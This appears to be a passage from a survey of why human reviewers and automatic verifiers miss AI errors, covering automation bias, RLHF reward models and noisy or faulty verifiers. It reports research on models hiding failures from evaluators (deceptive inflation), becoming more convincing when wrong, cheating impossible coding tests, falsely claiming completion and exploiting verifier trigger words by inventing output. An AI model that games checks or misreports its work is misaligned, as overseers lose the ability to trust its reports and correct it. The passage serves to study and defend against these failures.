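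Experience sometimes protects reviewers from an AI's errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans on which an AI had marked aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers rated the scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. The groups were small, but the result suggests that deference is not a fixed feature of human review.

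*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a trusted system deteriorates. Its randomised trial had 48 participants, whom the paper describes as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then asked them to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The AI's recommendations were right 90% of the time in the first block, then 60%, 50% and 0%. In the last block, each recording also came with a picture of a different heart sound, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

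Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so participants gave its wrong answer 42% of the time. They resisted it somewhat, as they were more accurate than the AI in each of the last three blocks. But they would have done better without it. Half of them had to give their own classification before seeing the AI's, and the accuracy of these first answers did not decline significantly as the AI got worse.

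Schlicker and colleagues had expected people to be better at overriding bad advice if they classified the sound before seeing the AI's answer, an approach psychologists call cognitive forcing. They were not, and in the last block their final accuracy was 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Participants' confidence in their own judgement declined sooner than their trust in the AI. The researchers tentatively suggest that some participants took the disagreements as a sign of their own mistakes.

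After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes. The AI always deteriorated in the same order, and the mismatched pictures appeared at the same time as its worst performance, so the trial can't separate their effects. It also tested medical advice rather than the labelling of training data. But people who review a model's answers usually see each answer before forming their own view, as did the participants who saw the AI's recommendation first. If these reviewers defer to the model in the same way, some of its errors will enter the training data as approved answers.

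A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In the coding experiment, participants resolved 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing checks. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive.

Mitchell and colleagues worry that training on such approvals could create a feedback loop. Tired users may approve anything that reads fluently, so a system that learns from their approvals could produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, making careful review even less likely. The researchers base this concern on separate findings about fatigue, automation and user preferences, and they do not measure the loop as a whole.

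### Whether AI errors will become harder to spot

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that errors in AI-generated research will be harder to identify than errors in human research. They consider a plan to have AI agents do much of the research on making later AI systems safe. Much of this work consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of honesty tests implies about how a model will behave after release. They expect undetected errors even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone, and give five reasons why these errors would be worse than in human research.

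The first reason Bowkis and colleagues give is that training optimises AI research for human approval, so the remaining errors are those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Part of this effect is arithmetic, since hidden errors came to dominate in the earlier example mainly because the visible ones disappeared. They also suggest that this training could make errors increasingly hard to spot over time. This prediction depends on whether models learn what their reviewers overlook, including any biases in the preferences those reviewers express.

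They also expect AI agents to make "alien" mistakes, which don't resemble human ones. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) provides some evidence that the mistakes differ, based on running automatic code checkers on human and AI programs. In Python, more than half of the defects in human code concerned interfaces, while code from two of the AI models had many structural problems that were rare in human code. But standard checking software found all of these defects, so the comparison provides no evidence that AI mistakes are harder to notice. The coding experiment can't settle this either, because the researchers designed its silent defects themselves.

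The third reason is that errors may be correlated, since agents that share weights, training methods and data may make the same mistake in many places. Suppose ten papers all conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high as 20%. Current agents do share weights and data, but how strongly this correlates their errors in research is an open question. Human scientists share assumptions too. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an "aether" that does not exist.

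The argument about volume has better support. Agents can produce research faster than people can, so reviewers must search more evidence for hidden connections and are under pressure to do it quickly. The experiments on rare targets and automation bias make it plausible that a larger workload would lower detection rates, although none of them varied how much AI research people had to review.

The fifth reason is that the solutions for superhuman systems may rest on arguments people cannot follow at all. This is purely a prediction, but if it came true, reviewers would have a blind spot that extra time and attention could not remove.

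Bowkis and colleagues concede that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, because models often state their intentions in their written reasoning or take obviously deceptive actions. They report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said that it had finished in 29% of samples. Evaluators could measure these rates because they knew the tasks were impossible, so any report of success had to be false. A reviewer judging work on an open research question has no known answer to compare it against. In most fields, later experiments eventually expose such mistakes, but if a dangerous model is mistakenly declared safe, the developer may release it before anyone discovers the mistake.

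## Human preference data and reward models

The reward model in RLHF learns from a limited number of human comparisons and then scores many outputs that nobody reviews. If annotators overlook a kind of error, the reward model can fail to penalize it in all of those outputs.

### From comparisons to rewards

The formula given earlier, in which a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), is called the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by 2 wins 88%. Conversely, if A wins a share P of its comparisons with B, A's score minus B's is ln(P / (1 − P)).

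To score answers that nobody has compared, developers train a neural network on the recorded choices. For a prompt x, a chosen answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, training minimises

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

This loss is 0.13 if the network scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen answer 2 points below. Training therefore raises the scores of answers like the chosen ones and lowers the scores of answers like the rejected ones, whatever the annotator's reasons for the choice.

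Suppose responses A and B are equally good except that B contains a false claim, and anyone who notices the claim scores B 2 points lower. If everyone notices, A wins 88% of comparisons and the reward model learns the full penalty. If one annotator in ten notices and the others choose at random, A wins only 54%, and the model learns a penalty of 0.15. The comparisons would look the same if everyone had noticed a flaw worth 0.15, so a developer can't tell from them whether a flaw is minor or hard to notice.

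The false claim might also make B sound better informed, adding 0.5 to its score for every annotator. B then wins 62% of comparisons among annotators who miss the falsehood and 18% among those who notice it. Overall it wins 58%, so the reward model scores it about 0.3 higher than A, and reinforcement learning favours the false claim. Even if the reward model could recognise the falsehood, training would not teach it to penalise the claim more heavily, because it is trained only to predict the annotators' choices.

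### When people see only part of what happened

If evaluators see everything relevant and choose according to a rule like Bradley–Terry, enough comparisons reveal the difference in return (total reward) between any two courses of events, which is all a developer needs to find the best policy. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when evaluators see only part of the events, such as a log of an agent's commands.

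In their model, an evaluator who sees an observation o considers which sequences of events could have produced it. The evaluator assigns each sequence s′ a probability B(s′ | o) and judges the episode by its expected return,

Ĝ(o) = Σ B(s′ | o) · G(s′),

where G is the true return and the sum covers all sequences. Standard RLHF treats the evaluator's choices as if they reflected G, so it learns Ĝ instead. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons and observations that depend only on the events, RLHF favours the policy with the highest average Ĝ. In other words, it selects the policy with the highest return as people believe it to be. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the policy behaved would still get its average return right, but evaluators don't normally have that knowledge.

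This can go wrong in two ways. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows "deceptive inflation" if it looks better to the evaluator and the evaluator overestimates its return by more on average. It shows "overjustification" if its true return is lower but the evaluator underestimates it by less on average. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that, ties aside, any suboptimal policy that RLHF selects must show at least one of these failures compared with the optimal policy. Deceptive inflation is defined by what the evaluator believes and does not require any intent from the model.

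In their main example, an agent installs a graphics driver. It can then stop, try to install CUDA (Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips) with normal logging, or try with a command that discards error messages. Installing the driver adds 1 to the agent's reward, and installing CUDA adds another 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts 1 more. The evaluator sees only the log, which looks the same whether the agent stops after the driver or hides a failed CUDA installation, because it shows only the driver in both cases.

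Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and an evaluator who sees only the driver in the log thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure. The evaluator then values this log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. Since a visible failure is worth −4, hiding a failure raises its apparent return from −4 to −2 but lowers the true return from −4 to −5. The table gives the average returns for this case and for one in which CUDA rarely installs and the evaluator is more suspicious.

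| After installing the driver | True return (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Apparent return | True return (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the best policy is to try CUDA with normal logging, but hiding errors looks better (4.5 against 3.5), so RLHF selects that instead, an example of deceptive inflation. In the second case, the best policy is to stop, because CUDA nearly always fails. But the suspicious evaluator takes the short log as a sign of a hidden failure, so stopping looks worst. In an example of overjustification, RLHF selects trying CUDA with normal logging, because the log proves that the agent has hidden nothing.

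Suspicion is therefore an unreliable remedy. In the first case, RLHF selects the right policy once the evaluator's suspicion exceeds five sixths. When CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, no level of suspicion works, because RLHF selects the policy that hides errors if suspicion is below five sixths and the policy that makes a pointless but visible attempt to install it if suspicion is above.

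An evaluator can also trust an agent's silence too much or too little. In a companion example, the agent's second task is to install NumPy, which by default shows no message when it installs successfully. If the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means success, the policy that looks best to the evaluator skips the installation. At only 10%, the best-looking policy produces long logs that the evaluator would rather not see.

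Lang and colleagues also tried adjusting the learning method to account for the evaluator's limited view. In four simulated cases where standard RLHF chose wrongly, the adjusted method found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. It failed in the first CUDA case, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. Different sets of values can therefore produce identical choices, and more comparisons would not distinguish them. The adjusted method also requires knowing what the evaluator believes on seeing each log, which a developer could at best estimate.

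The theory assumes that evaluators calculate expected returns, which real people do not do, and it describes the policy that training would favour with unlimited data. It therefore predicts the direction in which preference training pushes a model, but not how far a real model will move. The result also applies to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

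### Factual errors and confident answers

An annotator who reads a chatbot's answer can usually see all of it, but checking its facts takes effort. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) examined how much factual errors affect people's ratings. They collected 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by four language models. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. A separate group rated each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

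The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. The first group had found these factual errors after being told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Raters without those instructions may have missed the errors, or noticed them and cared more about something else. In either case, a reward model trained on the ratings would learn a small penalty for factual errors.

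In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the answers by giving the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously and uncertainly or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers again marked errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates.

| Style of answer | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
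|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found about half as many errors in assertive answers as in ordinary ones, while the researchers found slightly more in the assertive answers. If all the crowdworkers' flags were correct, they detected about 57% of the errors in cautious answers, 21% in ordinary ones and 9% in assertive ones. These figures are rough because the researchers checked only about 60 outputs in each style and were not neutral judges. The researchers also used the crowdworkers' most common verdict on each output, which probably lowered the crowdworkers' detection rates, as majority voting did in the earlier example.

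Carelessness explains little of this. Hosking and colleagues paired some prompts with answers written for other prompts, and the crowdworkers rated these below the answer beside them more than 97% of the time. But they also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, although an answer's truth doesn't depend on the prompt. The researchers suspect that people form a first impression that influences how they judge each type of error. If so, people may check the facts less carefully when an answer impresses them in other ways.

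Assertive answers also received higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68, though part of this may be because better answers seem more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of quality. The researchers present this as preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive, but it is weak evidence because the two models differed in many other ways. The finding about detection rates is stronger because the researchers controlled how assertive the answers were. It means that a model could earn higher ratings for a wrong answer by changing its tone without fixing the error.

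Having annotators check for specific errors before they rate overall quality is easy to do and helps a little. When people did this, their ratings reflected those errors more closely. This gives more weight to the errors annotators find, but it doesn't address the ones they still miss.

### Choices that annotators do not recognise

Developers might hope to catch bad labels by asking annotators to explain their choices. *Aligning to Illusions* tested this with choice blindness, a psychology method in which experimenters secretly swap what a person has chosen. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some choices, a new page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to justify the choice. Four times per person, it showed the answer they had rejected.

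Participants failed to report the swap in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps. One participant compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that mentioned the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other explanation, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

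The experiment shows that an annotator's explanation is poor evidence that the recorded label matches their choice. It does not show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the swap came after the participant had chosen, and in ordinary data collection the original choice would stand. Participants also saw only one answer on the second page, and some who stayed silent may have noticed the swap. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people described the manipulation although they had reported none of their swaps. Recording errors occur in practice. According to the same paper, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, went unnoticed until somebody inspected the data by hand months after its release. Correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

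Another experiment in the paper tested whether developers would notice bad labels from the reward model's performance. It reversed some of the labels in a dataset of 160,800 comparisons, trained reward models on the result, and evaluated them on comparisons with the original labels. The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model scores the human-preferred answer higher. Reversing 10% of the labels at random lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive, halving when about 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one.

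In the same experiment, structured errors did more damage than random ones. Reversing a random 30% of labels changed the smaller model's preference on about 20% of test pairs, while reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps changed it on about 40%. Subtle errors may do similar damage if annotators tend to overlook them in pairs of answers that are otherwise close.

Each reward model then picked the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The model trained with half its labels reversed, which made them pure noise, picked no better than chance, but the scores it gave its chosen answers still rose as it had more to choose from. A developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving. The picks were judged using a reward model trained on the original labels, so the experiment measured agreement with the original annotators,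 not whether the answers were true. Ordinary accuracy tests have the same limitation. If the annotators who label the test set share a blind spot with those who labelled the training set, a reward model can reproduce that blind spot in full and still score perfectly.

### Whether training makes wrong answers more convincing

The earlier example of repeated training assumed fixed detection rates, but training could also lower them by changing how a model presents its mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge a model's outputs before and after RLHF.

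The study used two tasks with known ground truth. In QuALITY, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five reviewers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct and could consult the passage. In APPS, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether the program was correct and could run it on their own tests. Reviewers in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model had produced an output.

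For QuALITY, the researchers trained the model once with a reward model built for the task and once with a general one built from users' preferences between chatbots. For APPS, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available, because reviewers in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval by reviewers | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | False acceptance, before and after RLHF |
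|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Reviewers approved more outputs after training, although the models barely became more accurate. False acceptance rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points on APPS (relative increases of about 59% and 62%). The paper's abstract gives the percentage-point increases with a per cent sign. Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptance only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise cannot be due to easier mistakes dropping out. Reviewers did not put in less effort either, since they used the full three minutes on QuALITY in both conditions and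 spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems with the training. In the QuALITY experiments, both reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the argument without the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model being trained received the story, but the code cut it off after a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words). When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to assess the shortened stories, it judged that 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set lacked enough information to answer the questions. When they reran the original code, the trained models chose answer A nearly every time in some runs and answer B nearly every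 time in others.

They then fixed the setup that used the general reward model by giving both models the full story, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and having the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. When they kept the new model and prompts but removed the story, accuracy remained close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the gain.

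Chandna and colleagues fixed only this one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. For APPS, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. They did not retrain that model, but would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. They also accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025 is a well-known example.

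The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They had withheld the story to imitate reviewers who lack time to check a long text, and earlier experiments on overseeing AI had also restricted what judges could see. They said shortened inputs are common in popular training software, though leading companies may be able to avoid them. They still regard the effect as unintended because they had not prompted the models to deceive people, trained them on examples of deception or deliberately rewarded it. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentioned these restrictions, and that the judges in the earlier work had help from debates or a tool for verifying quotations.

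In the QuALITY experiment, people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, even though they could consult the passage and earned more for being right. The models' reward in training depended on an argument's plausibility, and they usually lacked the information to answer correctly, so a better-sounding argument was almost the only way to increase the reward. This fits the theory of Lang and colleagues, in which training improves whatever the overseer can see. But the results do not show that ordinary RLHF has this effect, and 24.1 points is not a sound estimate for a commercial model whose reward model can read the source.

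Nobody showed the repaired experiment's outputs to human reviewers, so the answers that were still wrong, just under 30%, may have become more convincing, less convincing or neither.

The APPS result has held up better. Many of the trained model's wrong programs passed all three to five tests that a reviewer wrote, whereas wrong programs from before training typically failed the first test. The trained model's wrong programs also had more complex structure and fewer helper functions, which made them harder to check by reading. The limit on length may have contributed to this difference in structure, but it less easily explains why the programs passed the reviewer's tests. A reward for passing two simple tests would produce such programs, and in this setting the reward came from an automatic check, not a model of human preferences.

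## Automatic checkers, random misses and systematic misses

An automatic verifier can accept errors and flag correct work, even though fatigue and a confident tone don't affect it. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that which of these two mistakes is more common depends mainly on what the verifier checks and who built it.

Programs that compare a final answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, for example by treating 0.5 and 1/2 as different. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 maths problems, one such program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used for the same task rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

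Test suites usually err by accepting wrong programs, because they run each one on only a few inputs. When researchers used 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a common set of programming problems, models' measured success fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9%. Adding tests can also introduce errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to repair weak suites were defective and rejected the reference solution.

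### Random errors and the learning signal

Let r be the true reward, 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the verifier accepts a share a of wrong outputs and rejects a share b of correct ones, and that within each group it errs purely at random. A wrong output then earns a on average, and a correct one earns 1 − b. One formula covers both cases:

E[observed reward | r] = a + (1 − a − b)r.

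Every output receives the constant a, whether right or wrong. Methods that compare each output with its group's average cancel this constant, because it raises the average by the same amount. This leaves the true reward multiplied by the J introduced earlier, 1 − a − b.

For example, suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, so J is 0.7. If 40% of the model's answers are correct, the average reward is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.48. Correct answers earn 0.9 on average, which is 0.42 above the group's average, and wrong answers earn 0.2, which is 0.28 below it. With a perfect verifier, the gaps would be 0.6 and 0.4. The verifier's errors shrink both gaps to 70% of that size, but training still favours correct answers. If the verifier instead accepted 60% of wrong answers and rejected 50% of correct ones, J would be −0.1, and training would favour wrong answers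 because they would earn more on average.

This scaling is exact for methods that only subtract the average. Dividing by the standard deviation, as in *DeepSeek-R1*, changes the signal's size further, but not its direction.

Developers who know a and b can undo the distortion by replacing each observed reward R with (R − a)/J. In the example, an accepted answer counts as 1.14 and a rejected one as −0.29. These rewards average 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. When J is small, the correction also magnifies chance variation.

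Rad and colleagues tested the theory on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters that was learning to write Python. They flipped the verdicts of a test suite at random and trained the model for 1,410 steps. It had solved about 12.8% of new problems before training.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | New problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
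| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

In theory, as long as J is positive, random errors only slow learning, so a J of 0.5 would mean roughly twice as many steps. These runs were too short to confirm that noisy training eventually catches up. The prediction also assumes that developers do not penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. With a penalty, training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a smaller J leaves more wrong answers there. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, with a penalty and a fixed training budget, in which random flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Those experiments also left out a standard safeguard against large updates, which may explain part of the loss.

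The two runs with a J of 0.3 suggest that false acceptances do more harm than false alarms, but this may depend on how good the model already is. In Rad and colleagues' equations, the gap between the average scores of correct and wrong outputs is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. About 87% of the programs were wrong at the start, so the standard deviation was about 0.44 for the verifier that made only false acceptances and 0.19 for the one that made only false alarms. The signal from the verifier that made only false alarms was therefore more than twice as strong. By the same calculation, the verifier that made only false acceptances would give the stronger signal once more than half of the programs were correct.

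### Planted faults in a perfect verifier

A model can't learn anything from a random miss, because no feature of the output makes the miss more likely. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues studied misses that do depend on the output. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always verify correctly, and added known faults to the verifier. They also kept the correct verdicts, so they could track the true success rate throughout training.

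The models were Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. Each training step used 256 answers, four to each of 64 questions, and training lasted up to 500 steps. The researchers then tested each trained model on 500 new questions.

| Fault in the verifier | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% |
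| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false alarms mostly delayed learning, though OLMo still finished 13.5 points behind when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers at random. When the verifier rejected a common format, the models stopped using it and then learned normally. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, so hardly any correct answers earned a reward at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to write answers that the language detector misclassified, and both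 then improved at the sums. But if a verifier rejects everything in a whole subject, a model can't avoid the false alarms this way and gets no useful signal there.

The verifier that accepted near misses produced a plateau. By about step 50, the models had learned to get close, so the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer and learning stalled. Accuracy did not fall, because getting close to the right answer does not conflict with getting it right. "Certainly" also produced a plateau, while "python" made training collapse.

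The verifier's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. In one test, Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept near misses only above the correct answer or only below it, which halved the accepted range. It then wrongly accepted fewer answers at the start, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. Rewarding errors on only one side probably taught the model to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

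### Why one trigger word did more damage than another

Models rewarded for saying "Certainly" opened with the word and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. Those rewarded for saying "python" wrote code, which was never run, and made up its output. One answered −33.054 to a sum whose correct total is 79.637. The verifier gave the answers with made-up output full marks, so training reinforced inventing output at the expense of real arithmetic.

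Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with what they call a trigger's conditional advantage. For each answer y, they calculated A*(y), the same group-relative score as in *DeepSeek-R1* but based on the true reward. They then averaged this over S, the set of answers that contain the trigger t:

C(t) = (1/|S|) Σ A*(y), summed over the answers y in S.

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct. Each correct answer has an A* of +1.73 and each wrong one has an A* of −0.58. If five answers contain the trigger, the conditional advantage is +0.81 when three of them are correct and −0.12 when only one is.

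To test whether this number predicts the damage, they trained about 60 copies of OLMo, each with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. The phrase was different for each copy, and every phrase appeared in between 5% and 15% of the untrained model's answers. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern.

| Phrase that the verifier always accepts | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
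|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau whether they were common or rare. They tend to appear in correct answers, so training on correct answers spread them too, until nearly everything passed. For phrases with a negative conditional advantage, the starting frequency mattered more. "Reason step by" was common enough for training to reinforce it, and the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" started only seven percentage points lower, but correct answers displaced it and the fault did almost no harm.

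The effect also depended on how reliably the fault worked. When the verifier accepted answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the models did not exploit the fault and training was close to normal, probably because a wrong answer containing the word earned 0.5 on average, while a correct answer earned 1.

The same checker fault can badly harm one model without affecting another. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so rewarding the word had no effect. Accepting near misses caused a collapse in the same model at every threshold tested except the strictest, perhaps because the model was already good at getting close to the correct answer.

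Egashira and colleagues then restored the perfect verifier for some training steps. Using it on one step in ten was enough that most runs that had plateaued were only delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse required it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier provided no training signal because it accepted everything, so the useful training came from the perfect one. A developer with a small number of reliable verdicts may therefore be able to repair the milder damage without finding the fault.

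The main patterns held across three random seeds, other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But all the experiments used one arithmetic task and artificial faults, and real verifiers may have several faults that interact. Calculating a conditional advantage also requires knowing the trigger and the true reward, so the method is more useful for explaining damage from a known fault than for predicting damage from one the developer hasn't noticed.

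### Results that show tolerance

Other experiments found that training can still work when many rewards are wrong. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, so that wrong answers earned a reward and correct ones did not. This lowered J to 0.2. As Gupta and Joshi report, the Qwen2.5-7B model still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when trained on clean rewards. At 50% flips, where J is zero, the model did not learn. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed at 30% flips, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

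Higher scores on this benchmark do not always show that the rewards taught the model anything. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Shao and colleagues in which random rewards improved a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes this to the model having already seen many of the problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated calculations, correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards produced little, and inverted rewards made performance collapse. Other researchers dispute that explanation, but the result for random rewards is a reason to be cautious about tolerance of reward errors measured on Qwen models and old maths problems.

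Bridgewater's *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026) questions another claim, that training on "100% incorrect" answers lowers performance by only 5%. Some of the labels that researchers believe are wrong may be correct. Gupta and Joshi report that when Zhu and Kang built a set of bad labels from a model's rejected answers, 16.4% were correct.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP collection, each with three tests. In the main experiment, they sometimes reversed every test result for all of the model's attempts at a problem. Up to a 20% chance of reversal, the final score on 90 other problems stayed within 1 percentage point of the score with clean rewards. The loss was about 2 points at 30% and much larger at 40% and above. With so few problems and runs, the uncertainty is wider than these differences.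 At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Reversing every verdict in a group flips the sign of every score in it. If this happens with probability p, the average signal is the clean signal multiplied by 1 − 2p, which is again J. Reversing individual verdicts at the same rate gives the same J but seemed to do more harm. At a 10% rate, the best result was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 for clean rewards. This may be because a single error can create a signal where there should be none. If all eight programs in a group are wrong, a perfect verifier gives them equal scores, and so does one that reverses the whole group. But a verifier that reverses only one verdict gives that wrong program a score of +2.65, and training reinforces it.

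Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, and they state that these experiments do not model persistent blind spots. They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether a program would pass, and these models' errors could follow a pattern. With a 30-billion-parameter model as the judge, the true score peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. They ran each judge only once.

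### Incomplete test suites

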